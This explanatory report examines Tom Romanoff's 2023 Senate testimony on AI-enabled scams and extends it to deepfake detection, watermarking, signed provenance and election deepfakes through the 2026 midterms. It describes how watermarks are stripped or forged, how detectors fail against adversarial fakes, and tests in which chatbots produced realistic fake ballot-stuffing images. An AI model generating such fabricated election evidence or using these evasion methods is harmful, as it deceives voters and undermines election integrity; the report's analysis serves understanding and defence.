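# Tom Romanoff on deepfakes, AI-generated content and election integrity

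## Who Tom Romanoff is and what he told the Senate about deepfakes

Tom Romanoff is a technology policy specialist who directed the Technology Project at the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC), a Washington think tank, when Congress began to debate deepfakes. Deepfakes are realistic fakes, made with artificial intelligence, that show people saying or doing things they never said or did. Lawmakers worry mainly that criminals use them to steal money by impersonating relatives, officials and companies, and that political operatives can use them to fake a candidate's statements before a vote. Romanoff's fullest known statement on deepfakes is about fraud. He gave it on 16 November 2023 to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, at a hearing on scams against older Americans. Any account of his views on AI and elections has to start from that testimony.

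BPC describes its method as "combining the best ideas from both parties" in a note on its copy of Romanoff's *Testimony on Modern Scams* (2023). Romanoff led its research and advocacy on technology, which covered content moderation, data privacy, the digital divide and AI. In his *Written Testimony* (2023), he told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that the AI work began in 2018, when BPC partnered with Representatives Will Hurd and Robin Kelly to draft a national AI strategy. In his spoken statement, printed in full in the committee's *Modern Scams* (2024), he gave the year as 2019. BPC consulted hundreds of experts, and the House passed the result as House Resolution 1250, with seven more sponsors from both parties. Such a resolution expresses the view of one chamber and has no legal force, so it is better evidence of BPC's access to lawmakers than of any effect on AI.

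Romanoff came to the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) from government technology work. According to BPC's profile, *Tom Romanoff*, he spent several years working on government-wide computing and cybersecurity policy with the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. He also advised chief information officers and chief information security officers across the government, with the Food and Drug Administration among his clients. Before his federal work, he helped the United Nations Development Programme modernise its data systems. His background is in how large institutions run and secure their computers, not in disinformation research or election law, and his testimony is most concrete on proving identity and on data quality.

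He has since left BPC. ACM's press release of 15 January 2025, *Premiere Computing Society Names Seasoned Technology Policy Strategist as Policy Director* (2025), announced his appointment at the Association for Computing Machinery, the world's largest computing society, and listed the BPC post as his most recent one. The exact date of his departure is not public. He coordinates ACM's policy work around the world, and was also an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon University when he was appointed. No announcement of a later move has surfaced. ACM issues its policy papers through committees, so they are not evidence of Romanoff's own views.

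### Generative AI, synthetic media, deepfakes and voice clones

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video. Romanoff described generative AI to the senators as a computer's ability to produce content on its own. He credited most of its progress to the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer takes in a whole passage at once and weighs each part against the others, which makes it practical to train on very large datasets.

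Synthetic media is a broad term, which *Synthetic Media Policy* (Goodman, Williams and Hendrix, 2025) applies to text, imagery, video and audio that AI has generated or altered. A deepfake is narrower. It has to be realistic and misrepresent a person, so an AI-made picture of an empty beach is synthetic media but not a deepfake. Everyday usage is looser. Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026) explains deepfakes as manipulated videos or images of a person, which leaves out sound, while Ferraro (2026), a lawyer who used to advise the Secretary of Homeland Security, uses "deepfakes" to mean any AI-generated media. Romanoff was similarly loose. He gave "deepfakes", for images, and "voice cloning" as the common names for synthetic media, though he also warned the senators that nobody had settled what counts as synthetic media.

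Voice cloning uses a recording of a person's voice to generate new speech in that voice, and it takes little skill. A fraudster can copy a few seconds of speech from a social media video, feed them into a cloning tool and type what the voice should say. Security researchers tried this in April 2023 for McAfee's *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023) and found more than a dozen tools, some of them free. With three or four seconds of audio, they cloned a colleague's voice and rated the result an 85% match. With more effort, they reached 95%. Both figures are the researchers' own ratings of likeness, not the share of listeners the clone would fool.

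The same technique can imitate politicians' voices as well as grandchildren's. Senator Richard Blumenthal told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that he had opened one of his own hearings with a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, in an imitation of his voice built from his Senate floor speeches. He said that the recording sounded exactly like him and that the words could easily have passed for his.

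### The case Romanoff made

Romanoff was one of four witnesses. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, spoke before him. In 2020, Schildhorn got a call from what sounded like his son, in tears after a car crash and an arrest. People posing as a public defender and courthouse staff then came on the line, all within about two minutes. Schildhorn was ready to pay $9,000 until his real son video-called him. The police told him they could not help because he had lost no money. Steve Weisman, who teaches white-collar crime at Bentley University, and Tahir Ekin, who studies health care fraud at Texas State University, spoke after Romanoff.

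Romanoff began by saying that generative AI had become so good that most people could no longer tell its output from human work. If that is right, a swindler no longer needs fluent English or a talent for mimicry. The technology then lets him create better deceptions, attempt more of them, and aim each one at a chosen victim, all at lower cost. The risk of getting caught is small because the law is unclear and many schemes start abroad.

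He cited no study for the claim about perception. Surveys lend it some support, but they measure people's confidence rather than their skill, and people who doubt themselves may still guess better than chance. In a McAfee survey, 70% of adults either thought they could not tell a cloned voice from a real one or did not know whether they could. More than half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in September 2025 that they were not confident they could detect AI-generated content, according to Capital News Service.

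The claim about cost is better supported, and it describes AI making existing crimes worse more than creating a new kind. Weisman told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that the "grandparent scam", in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, was about fourteen years old and that AI had made it worse. When the committee returned to the subject in July 2026, its chairman, Scott (2026), similarly said that AI had made existing scams more effective and lowered the barrier to entry for criminals.

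Even so, Romanoff wanted a balanced approach that curbs abuse and keeps the benefits, and he did not ask Congress to hold the technology back. He said generative AI could help to detect elder abuse, relieve loneliness and improve medicine, and that people who defend computer networks already depend on AI because no human can read that much data. Hardly anyone at the hearing would have objected to a balanced approach. Senator Mike Braun, the committee's senior Republican, warned against smothering AI, and Ekin also spoke of striking a balance. Romanoff's call for balance is therefore weak evidence of where he would draw a line when curbing abuse conflicts with keeping the benefits.

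His practical advice is more distinctive. Some banks accepted a customer's voice as proof of identity, and a reporter had recently used this to break into their own account. Romanoff recommended requiring several proofs at once, so that a voice alone is never enough. For families, he suggested a password agreed in advance and never sent by email. Schildhorn replied that this is a lot to ask of a parent who believes their child is hurt and in jail, and he put more hope in bank tellers who question unusual withdrawals. (The printed transcript attributes this reply to Weisman, but the speaker talks about his son Brett, who is Schildhorn's son.) Both of Romanoff's suggestions rely on checking where a call comes from rather than judging whether the voice sounds real. Near the end of the hearing, he extended the idea to media in general, saying that people would need better ways to confirm that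 an image or a voice comes from its supposed source.

He doubted that detectors and watermarks would stop determined criminals, and warned that an AI system trained to spot fraud can learn old prejudices. Companies had paid fines for credit decisions that discriminated by zip code or by the suffix of a name, and a model trained on such decisions would repeat the discrimination on a much larger scale. His comments on the law were general. He called President Biden's recent executive order on AI a step in the right direction and asked Congress to set common definitions.

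### The five risks

Romanoff listed five risks that he thought most dangerous to older adults:

1. Deepfakes and misinformation: fabricated images, video and audio that mislead the public, manipulate opinions or impersonate individuals.
2. Phishing and social engineering, meaning messages that trick people into giving up sensitive information. AI can imitate the writing style of someone the victim knows.
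3. Identity theft, with AI-made photographs and documents that get past identity checks.
4. Manipulation of financial markets through invented news or social media posts.
5. Automation of old frauds such as romance and lottery scams, which lets criminals reach many more victims.

Deepfakes come first on the list, and that entry is the closest the written testimony comes to politics. Phishing, identity theft and romance scams each require the victim to hand something over. A fake that manipulates opinion can do harm without this, so bank tellers, family passwords and multiple proofs of identity offer little protection against it. Romanoff did not explore this difference. He gave no example of a deepfake that had shifted public opinion, and the words "election" and "voter" do not appear in the testimony. Reading the first risk as a warning about elections is therefore an inference, though a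 reasonable one.

### His figures, checked

Romanoff told the committee that, according to the Federal Trade Commission, Americans lost $3.5 billion to online fraud in 2020 and nearly $9 billion in 2022. He said losses had tripled, but the 2022 figure was about two and a half times the 2020 figure. He wrote that AI was not behind all of these scams and that conflating total losses with the rise of generative AI misrepresents the problem. He was concerned that AI would make fraud easier and more common as criminals adopted it.

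The dates support him. ChatGPT opened to the public only in the last weeks of 2022, so nearly all of the increase came before most people had access to generative AI. Winters (2026) was less careful, testifying at the committee's July 2026 hearing that scam losses had "absolutely exploded" since generative AI became commercially available. Winters dated that to the end of 2023, but losses had already more than doubled by then. AI may well have contributed to later growth, but the rising total doesn't show how much.

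He was less exact with his figures on voice cloning, which came from McAfee. He said that one in four of more than 7,000 people surveyed had experienced an AI voice scam. McAfee surveyed 7,054 adults in seven countries, but only 10% said it had happened to them. Another 15% said they knew someone it had happened to. In the United States, the shares were 14% and 18% respectively. Even the lower figures call for some caution, because respondents had to judge for themselves whether a caller had used AI, and McAfee sells protection against identity theft.

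Romanoff found it "even more telling" that the survey came before ChatGPT was in wide use, because this meant voice cloning was already active by then. He was mistaken about the timing. The survey ran from 13 to 19 April 2023, and later in the same testimony he said ChatGPT had reportedly reached 100 million users that February. Schildhorn's call in 2020 still supports his conclusion that voice cloning was active before ChatGPT was widely used.

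Romanoff wrote that cloning a voice requires "less than three seconds" of audio, but McAfee's researchers used three to four. In his answers to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, he dated the three-second figure to 2020, three years before McAfee's test, so he either misspoke or had another source in mind. Weisman told the same senators that as little as thirty seconds would be enough. The difference hardly matters for public figures, because hours of their speech are already online.

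Romanoff also cited a survey in which 68% of baby boomers and members of Generation X said they did not use AI, and 88% were unclear about its effect on their lives. He did not name the survey, so the figures are hard to check.

### What else he has said

The known record of Romanoff's own statements on synthetic media comes from a single hearing:

- The written testimony of 16 November 2023, five pages long, which sets out the argument, the five risks and the figures. BPC posted the same text on its website.
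- His spoken statement that day, a shorter version with a stronger appeal to Congress to standardise definitions.
- His answers to senators during the hearing, on voice banking, family passwords, watermarks and the skills of federal agencies.
- His written replies to follow-up questions, which the committee printed in the hearing volume in 2024.

The Hill's *AI driving more sophisticated scams, tech scholars tell lawmakers* quoted the other three witnesses but not Romanoff. His remarks in ACM's January 2025 release are about the society and its volunteers and don't mention deepfakes. Web and news searches for his name from 2022 to 2026 found no other dated statement by him on synthetic media, although they may have missed articles on BPC's site or in the trade press. His colleagues at BPC have published on the subject, but their conclusions are not necessarily his.

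## Defining, detecting and marking synthetic media

Anyone who wants to detect or label synthetic media must first define it. Romanoff left the senators with two unanswered questions: whether any altered media counts as synthetic, and how to tell AI-generated media from "replicated" media. He did not explain "replicated". He may have meant a plain copy, such as a screenshot or a re-upload, which is easy to classify because a copy of a photograph is no more synthetic than the photograph. He may instead have meant a human imitation, such as an actor doing a candidate's voice, which is harder to classify.

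Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, likewise count anything that AI has generated or modified as synthetic media. They define authentic media as what a camera or microphone captures of real scenes and people. A lot of ordinary material fits both definitions. A holiday photo can, for example, because phone cameras routinely use AI to adjust brightness, often without the owner knowing. Young and colleagues expect most media to become a similar mixture.

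### Four hard cases

| Case | Synthetic? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| A portrait with a blemish retouched | Yes if the retoucher used an AI tool, no if they did the same work by hand | Hardly, though the same tools can remove a person from a scene |
| An impressionist's recording of a candidate | No | Yes if someone passes it off as the candidate, no if it is plainly comedy |
| A candidate's real speech, translated in a clone of their voice | Yes, all of it | Not about the candidate's views, if the translation is accurate. Listeners may wrongly think the candidate speaks their language |
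| Real footage with a false caption | No | Yes |

A file is synthetic because of how someone made it, but whether it deceives an audience also depends on the caption, the setting and what people already know. The same recording can be a joke on a comedy show and a fraud in a text message. Real footage with a false caption is the clearest example of media that is deceptive without being synthetic, and the footage contains nothing false for software to find.

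Lawmakers have not settled on a definition either. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) sorted 43 American and European bills and laws from 2022 to the start of 2025 by the content they cover. Seventeen cover anything made with any use of AI. Eight cover content that AI has "substantially" changed, with little further detail. Five apply if AI changed the meaning a reasonable person would take from the content, and ten apply if the content would falsely appear authentic. The other three set no scope.

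The seventeen broad bills cover the AI-retouched portrait, but probably none of the stricter ones do. The translated speech keeps its meaning, but it might still count as falsely authentic because the candidate never spoke those words. Almost none of the bills cover the impressionist or the false caption, because neither involves AI. One bill on deceptive media could cover the impressionist, since it includes fakes made with AI "or other means".

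The answer to Romanoff's question about altered media depends on the definition's purpose. A definition that counts every use of AI suits a record of how a file was made. A rule against deception that used the same definition would cover holiday photos processed with AI but miss false captions.

### Watermarks and who uses them

Romanoff makes his technical argument in only a few sentences of his testimony. Public AI tools may watermark what they produce, but tools built for fraud will not. Detectors are unreliable, especially against someone who trains an AI system to beat them. The result could be an arms race between people who make deepfakes and people who detect them.

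The kind of watermark he had in mind is a signal hidden in the content. When an AI tool makes an image, an encoder changes the pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. A decoder can later check for that pattern. Many watermarks also carry a reference number that links to a record of the file's origin. For text, the tool favours certain words over others that would work equally well, and the decoder checks whether the favoured words appear more often than chance would explain. This works only when the tool has some choice of words. Fábrega and colleagues point out that a model asked for the opening sentence of *Moby-Dick* has only one correct answer, so that answer can't carry a watermark.

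Romanoff was right to say only that public tools "may" use watermarks. As of September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of just three companies that had deployed hidden watermarks: Google, Meta and Amazon. Of the three, only Amazon let the public check for its watermark. OpenAI built one for text but never released it. In one survey, 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if its output carried a watermark. Companies have a reason to restrict access to their detectors, since an attacker who can query one freely can learn how to fool it, but voters and journalists gain nothing from a watermark they cannot check.

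Watermarks also have to survive ordinary editing. In a small test reported in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) gave five prompts, including an apology email and a short story about a robot, to one of Google's open models with Google's SynthID-Text watermark switched on. A second AI model then paraphrased and summarised each answer. With scores above 0.52 counted as a watermark, the decoder recognised four of the five originals and none of the ten reworded versions.

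The test used only five prompts, and it included no human-written text, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms. The scores were also close together, ranging from 0.505 to 0.527 for the originals and from 0.487 to 0.518 for the reworded versions. Even the originals barely passed, which suggests that the signal was weak from the start in this set-up. Google's own products may do better, but Young and colleagues also consider text watermarks too fragile for many uses and marks on images, audio and video more dependable.

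Many lawmakers have drafted bills that don't account for these limits. Fábrega and colleagues found five bills that used the word "watermark" without defining it. Another apparently meant a visible stamp, because it required the watermark to cover 30% of the content. Of the fourteen bills that called for hidden marks, only two mentioned any way of reading them. Taken literally, the other twelve would accept a watermark that nobody can detect. Ten of the 43 documents addressed how hard a mark should be to remove, but none addressed how hard it should be to forge. A forger could copy a company's watermark onto an offensive image to make the company look responsible for it.

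Romanoff's claim about fraud tools has held up well, and if anything he understated the problem. Anyone can download an open model, change it and run it privately, so a criminal does not need a program built for fraud. Fábrega and colleagues report that every existing watermark for open models is trivially easy to remove, and that nobody knows whether a durable one is possible. Young and colleagues expect skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, to defeat commercial tools' watermarks as well. Watermarks are therefore useful mainly against hobbyists and others who make little effort to hide what they did.

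### Detectors

A detector has to work without any hidden signal. Its developers train a program on many files they know to be real or fake, and the program learns statistical traces that separate the two groups. It then scores each new file and flags those that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more authentic files. The traces come from the generators that made the fake training files, and a newer generator may leave different ones.

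*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published detectors, each trained on a collection of manipulated faces from 2019, against fakes from newer video generators. The test set contained 271 real clips of one person speaking and 2,420 fakes of similar scenes, made with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. A detector's score is the percentage chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 50 is no better than chance. The nine detectors scored between 76 and 94 on an existing benchmark, but between 44 and 70 on the new clips.

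Old training data explains much of the drop. When Shykula and colleagues trained the best detector on clips from one of the new generators, it scored at least 93 on three of the four commercial systems but did no better than before on the fourth. Training it on a second new generator barely changed its average score, and training it on a third lowered the average. Newer training data can therefore restore a detector's performance, but does not do so reliably.

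Detectors also perform poorly on fakes in circulation. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost about half their score on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. Benchmark scores have kept rising, but *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) attributes much of the apparent progress to shortcuts, meaning quirks of a particular test set that help a detector pass without recognising forgery.

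Shykula and colleagues also tested people, which bears on Romanoff's claim that most people cannot tell AI content from human work. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips. They identified 52.6% of the fakes, which Shykula and colleagues describe as near chance, but they called only 24% of the real clips fake. Someone guessing blindly would have flagged both equally often, so the viewers could see some difference. That advantage disappeared for one open-source generator, which anybody can download, when it worked from the first frame of a real video. Viewers flagged only 25% of its fakes, about the same rate as for real clips. Its fakes were comparatively easy for several detectors to catch, so the detectors must pick up traces that people don't see. Romanoff's claim is too sweeping for video as a whole, but it's already true of some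 generators.

None of those fakes was designed to fool a detector. Young and colleagues guess that good private detectors are right about 95% of the time when the generator is known and no one has tried to evade detection. They report that some detectors have caught fewer than 70% of fakes under deliberate attack, and in some cases fewer than 30%. But when Microsoft's researchers added an attacker's images to a detector's training data, the attack's success rate fell from 41% to 2%. The researchers expect such training to stop the less sophisticated attackers.

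Romanoff wrote that an arms race "could" follow, but Young and colleagues treat it as permanent. The attacker has an advantage in timing, because a detector that learns to recognise a fake months later is little help to someone who has already sent money because of it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a detector that is right 95% of the time will raise mostly false alarms where fakes are rare. In a hypothetical example, a platform checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are synthetic. A detector that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the authentic items would flag 95 fakes and 495 authentic items.

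- It catches 95 of the 100 fakes.
- It wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 authentic items.
- It therefore flags 590 items in total, and only 95 of them, or 16%, are fake.

About five out of every six flagged items are authentic, while only 5 of the 9,410 items that the detector passes are fake. If half of the 10,000 items had been synthetic, 95% of the same detector's flags would have been correct. A flag is a good reason for a person to take a closer look, but a poor reason to delete anything when fakes are rare.

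A vendor's accuracy figure doesn't show any of this. The detector in the example is 95% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), which compared 36 detectors on 100 difficult images, had the reverse problem. Because 79 of the images were fake, a program that called everything fake would have been 79% accurate. The paper therefore ranked the detectors by a measure that gives such a program a score of zero. Commercial services typically scored highest, ahead of general-purpose AI models and most free detectors.

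### Signed provenance and missing marks

Signed provenance is a tamper-evident record that travels with a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft co-founded. It works in four steps:

1. A camera, editing program or AI tool writes a record of how and when it made the file, and of any edits.
2. It computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's exact contents, and adds the hash to the record.
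3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate ties that key to a named company or product.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature against a list of trusted signers and computes the hash again. If anyone has changed the file or the record, the check fails.

A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the content is true, because a signer can lie or stage a scene. The signed record is also easy to lose, and some social media sites drop it when a user uploads a file. Young and colleagues recommend pairing it with a watermark. They examined 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from signed records, watermarks and fingerprints, which are codes kept in a database to recognise similar files. Twenty of the combinations justified high confidence. Each of these included either an intact signed record or a watermark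 that led to a stored record with a matching hash, so a watermark alone was never enough.

A missing mark shows very little, because the file may come from a camera that does not sign or an AI tool that does not mark its output, or it may have lost its mark along the way. Most authentic files still have no signed record. But if a source such as a broadcaster is known to sign all its footage, people have reason to doubt an unsigned clip with its logo, although the clip may have lost its record. Young and colleagues worry that, as signing spreads, people will distrust all unsigned material, including genuine footage of atrocities from witnesses who could not sign it.

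A mark that is present can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. For example, someone can make a trivial AI edit to a genuine news photograph. The editing tool correctly records that it used AI, and a crude checker then publicly labels the picture as AI-generated. Conversely, a forger with a stolen signing certificate can present an AI image as a photograph taken with a camera.

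The attack on the news photograph exploits the same ambiguity as the retouched portrait. If any use of AI makes a picture synthetic, the checker is right to call the photograph synthetic, but the public is still deceived. Young and colleagues suggest that checkers show which part of the picture changed, next to the original, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters. Keeping the list of trusted signers up to date protects against stolen certificates, but only once someone has noticed the theft.

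Romanoff's argument doesn't cover marks that honest sources add to their own files. He was writing about criminals, who want to hide where a file came from, whereas an honest photographer, broadcaster or campaign wants people to know and so has good reason to sign. Young and colleagues call a signature on the original file the only protection that people can trust when someone claims that a real picture is fake. Microsoft has a stake in the standard, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who makes it. A forger can leave a file unsigned, but cannot easily sign it as a particular newspaper without that newspaper's key.

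A digital signature can also help expose false captions, which no detector can catch. If the camera signed the date and time, anyone who checks the record can tell if footage presented as today's is three years old. By January 2026, Google, Nikon, Leica and Canon were selling phones or cameras that could attach such records.

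## What deepfakes and AI-generated content do to elections

No dated comment by Romanoff on election deepfakes has been found. In his testimony about fraud, however, he claimed that generative AI makes deception in general cheaper, more plentiful and better targeted, a claim that can be tested with evidence from elections.

How a fake affects an election depends on its purpose. Some fakes misrepresent a candidate by inventing a statement or a scene. Others give voters false information about when, where or how to vote, which can keep people from casting a valid vote even if it doesn't change their views. Fakes can also fabricate evidence of fraud, such as a video of officials destroying ballots, which can do damage after the polls close, when people are deciding whether to accept the result.

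### The fake Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice asked them to "save your vote for the November election" and warned that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump, according to The Conversation's *Fake Biden robocall to New Hampshire voters*. Ramer (2024) explained in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* that the message falsely suggested that anyone who voted in the primary could not vote in November. Although the call imitated a candidate, its main harm was false information about voting.

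Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he was behind it. He said he wanted to warn the country about AI, not to influence the primary. He had paid Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician, $150 to make the recording. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) puts the reported cost of generating the audio at $1 and the time at under 20 minutes. Kramer estimated he spent about $500 in all.

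Those figures support Romanoff's points about cost and speed. They are weaker evidence on quantity and targeting, because fake robocalls existed before voice cloning and this one played the same message to everybody. Dan Weiner of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told Michigan Public (2024) that he saw AI as a "threat amplifier" more than a separate threat.

Nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the call, and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, called its effect on voting unclear. Kramer denied that it had reduced turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily even though supporters had to write in his name. Campaign Legal Center's podcast *Democracy Decoded* also called the trick "ultimately ineffective". But Biden could have lost some votes to the call and still won easily. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare turnout among people who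 got the call with turnout among similar people who did not.

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, ruled that existing law banned robocalls with AI-generated voices. It later proposed a $6 million fine for Kramer, which it confirmed in September 2024. New Hampshire also charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025.

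Romanoff had told senators that criminals who use AI run little risk of being caught. Kramer said he had planned to stay silent only until after South Carolina's primary in late February, but Carpenter took the story to NBC News first. Someone working from abroad who cloned the voice himself would leave no witness like Carpenter.

### BPC's exercises with election officials

Between April and July 2024, BPC held five tabletop exercises in Georgia, Pennsylvania, Michigan, North Carolina and Ohio, in which election officials and others talked through how they would handle imagined attacks of this kind. *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (Jackson, Weil and Adler, 2024) reports the results. Romanoff did not co-write it.

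Each exercise had four teams. One concentrated on election officials and another on outside groups such as journalists and technology companies. A "blue sky" team could imagine unlimited resources, while a team of "disruptors" invented new problems and introduced them halfway through. The scenarios fell into eight categories:

| Threat | Example | Response participants favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic misrepresentation in campaign messages | A candidate appears to say something damaging | Officials stay out of it, and journalists cover it cautiously, if at all |
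| False information about voting | A video tells voters to return ballots to the library | Spread the correct information widely and post a notice at the library |
| False claims of misconduct | Someone alters body-camera footage of election workers | Respond quickly and point out what does not match real procedure |
| Conspiracy theories about genuine errors | Someone has misprogrammed a ballot scanner | Investigate first, then explain the error openly |
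| Impersonation of officials | A caller posing as a senior state official changes the rules | Check through official channels and with colleagues |
| Spam | AI-written complaints flood an office | Answer in batches and ask senders to identify themselves |
| Security threats | White powder on ballots delays the count | Plan with the police in advance |
| Refusal to certify results | A local board blocks the outcome | Explain election procedure to judges beforehand |

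Jackson and colleagues concluded that AI mostly worsens existing problems. Romanoff made a similar point about scams to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, saying they were already difficult to stem before criminals used AI to amplify them. The similarity is closest for false voting information, which Jackson and colleagues wrote that AI can produce quickly and in large amounts, and tailor to particular audiences. In one scenario, AI-written text messages told people that a technical error had invalidated their postal ballots. Another involved false instructions in languages other than English, which small offices often have to answer with the help of Google Translate.

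The exercises also qualify Romanoff's claim, because better fakes would not always have worked better. Election officials said a fake call from the state's chief election official would not fool them, because nobody announces a major rule change that way and they would check it with other officials in a group chat. Several of the most alarming scenarios needed little or no AI because the deception was already easy. Anyone can put baking soda on a ballot, and people have already passed off real security footage of workers discarding old ballots as proof of fraud.

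Officials did not want to judge whether campaign messages were true, because that would look partisan. They were willing to act on falsehoods about voting procedure, and thought the best defence was accurate information from sources voters already trusted, ideally before a falsehood spread. That depends on voters recognising the official source, but only 31% of election offices' websites used a .gov address in 2024, and anyone can buy a .com address and imitate an office. Jackson and colleagues suggested that governments might do better to watermark their own messages than to try to mark everything AI makes. Like signing authentic photographs, this relies on honest parties, who have a motive to cooperate.

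All of this evidence reflects what experienced people expected. The exercises did not measure whether corrections reach voters or change their minds. Jackson and colleagues did not think officials could win over committed conspiracy theorists, and advised focusing on people who could still be persuaded.

### Fake candidates in the 2026 midterms

Deceptive fakes were fairly scarce in 2024. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites an international scientific panel that counted 215 cases of deepfake election disinformation across 50 countries. It also cites a review of 78 political uses of AI that year, half of which involved no intent to deceive. Both counts exclude unrecorded cases.

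By 2026, American campaigns were openly making deepfakes of their opponents. The best-known example is a video that the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released in March, according to Common Dreams. It shows a synthetic James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, speaking into the camera and reciting social media posts that the real Talarico wrote years earlier. At one point the fake seems to add, "So true." The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Talarico never filmed the video. The words "AI-generated" appear in small type in a lower corner.

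Talarico did write the posts, but a viewer could get a false idea of how he had said it or wrongly believe that he had chosen to repeat them on camera. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told KION that one such video was "hyper-realistic" despite a slight mismatch between sound and picture. He doubted that most people would immediately recognise it as fake.

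Other campaigns invented the content as well:

- In Georgia, Representative Mike Collins's campaign released a video in which Senator Jon Ossoff appears to admit that his vote to shut down the government will hurt farmers. Hurt and Skeet (2025), in *AI Fuels a new Wave of Political Lies*, criticised it.
- In Kentucky, an attack ad used AI images of the Republican congressman Thomas Massie holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen and checking into a hotel, as Gerbo (2026) reported.
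- An ad about Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, showed him laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

Some AI ads don't try to pass as real. In June, Citizens for Sanity, a Republican group, ran an ad in which a synthetic Talarico in a dress sang a parody of "Favorite Things". The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) put the cost of that campaign at six figures. Common Dreams said the ad was unlikely to fool most voters. According to The Bulwark, Talarico's staff still had to choose between condemning the ad, which would draw more attention to it, and ignoring it, which might let it spread unanswered.

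*How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, cites figures from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising. By October, the project had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. It considered the new total almost certainly too low because AI use is hard to spot.

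That is good evidence that AI ads have become more common, but it also shows that AI can make political deception only so much cheaper. The 220 ads averaged more than $600,000 each. AI can replace actors, locations and film crews, but a campaign still has to pay to reach an audience. The best-known fakes were also conventional attack ads aimed at the general public, so they are weak evidence that AI has improved targeting.

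Covert operations can avoid paying for advertising by getting others to publish their material. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes one that OpenAI stopped. Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. A few operatives could have done this without ChatGPT, but much more slowly.

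### Fraud evidence and voting advice from chatbots

People can now make fake evidence of election fraud with little more than a request to a chatbot. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes Toluse Olorunnipa of The Atlantic on tests in which several chatbots produced realistic pictures of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. The tests do not show that anyone used such pictures to dispute the November results.

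Chatbots are also poor at detecting these fakes. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, with follow-up tests in October. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. A voter who uploads a fake photograph and asks whether it is real may therefore get a wrong answer.

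The 2026 evidence on false voting information is less direct. PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026) reported a count by the cybersecurity company Check Point, which found that people registered about 1,300 web addresses containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" in January alone. Many may be harmless, since campaigns and civic groups also need websites, so the count measures opportunities for deception rather than actual deception.

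Romanoff's account of AI deception assumes a criminal who wants something from the victim, but a chatbot can also give a voter wrong instructions when nobody intends to deceive them. Then there is no criminal to deter or prosecute, and a watermark would not help because the voter already knows the answer comes from AI. An outdated deadline can keep someone from voting whether it comes from a chatbot or a malicious text message. Checking with the local election office, the remedy officials favoured in BPC's exercises, works in both cases.

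### Exposure, belief and changed votes

A fake affects an election only if someone sees it, believes it, and then votes differently or doesn't vote because of it. Each step needs its own evidence, since showing that people saw a fake doesn't show that they believed it.

Exposure is the easiest to document. With advertising budgets of $137 million, a great many people probably saw AI-generated ads. A survey that Xinhua cites found that one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race, and about twice as many had already received election details through an AI search summary. Yet only 1% of respondents considered AI their most credible source of election information, though people may still trust it for routine details such as a polling place's opening hours.

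There is less evidence about whether voters believe deepfakes. Farid's judgement of a video is an expert's opinion, not a survey of voters. Shykula and colleagues' volunteers identified only about half of the fakes they saw, but they were watching silent five-second clips. Someone watching an attack ad has more information to judge by, including the sponsor's motives, what they know about the candidate, and sometimes a label.

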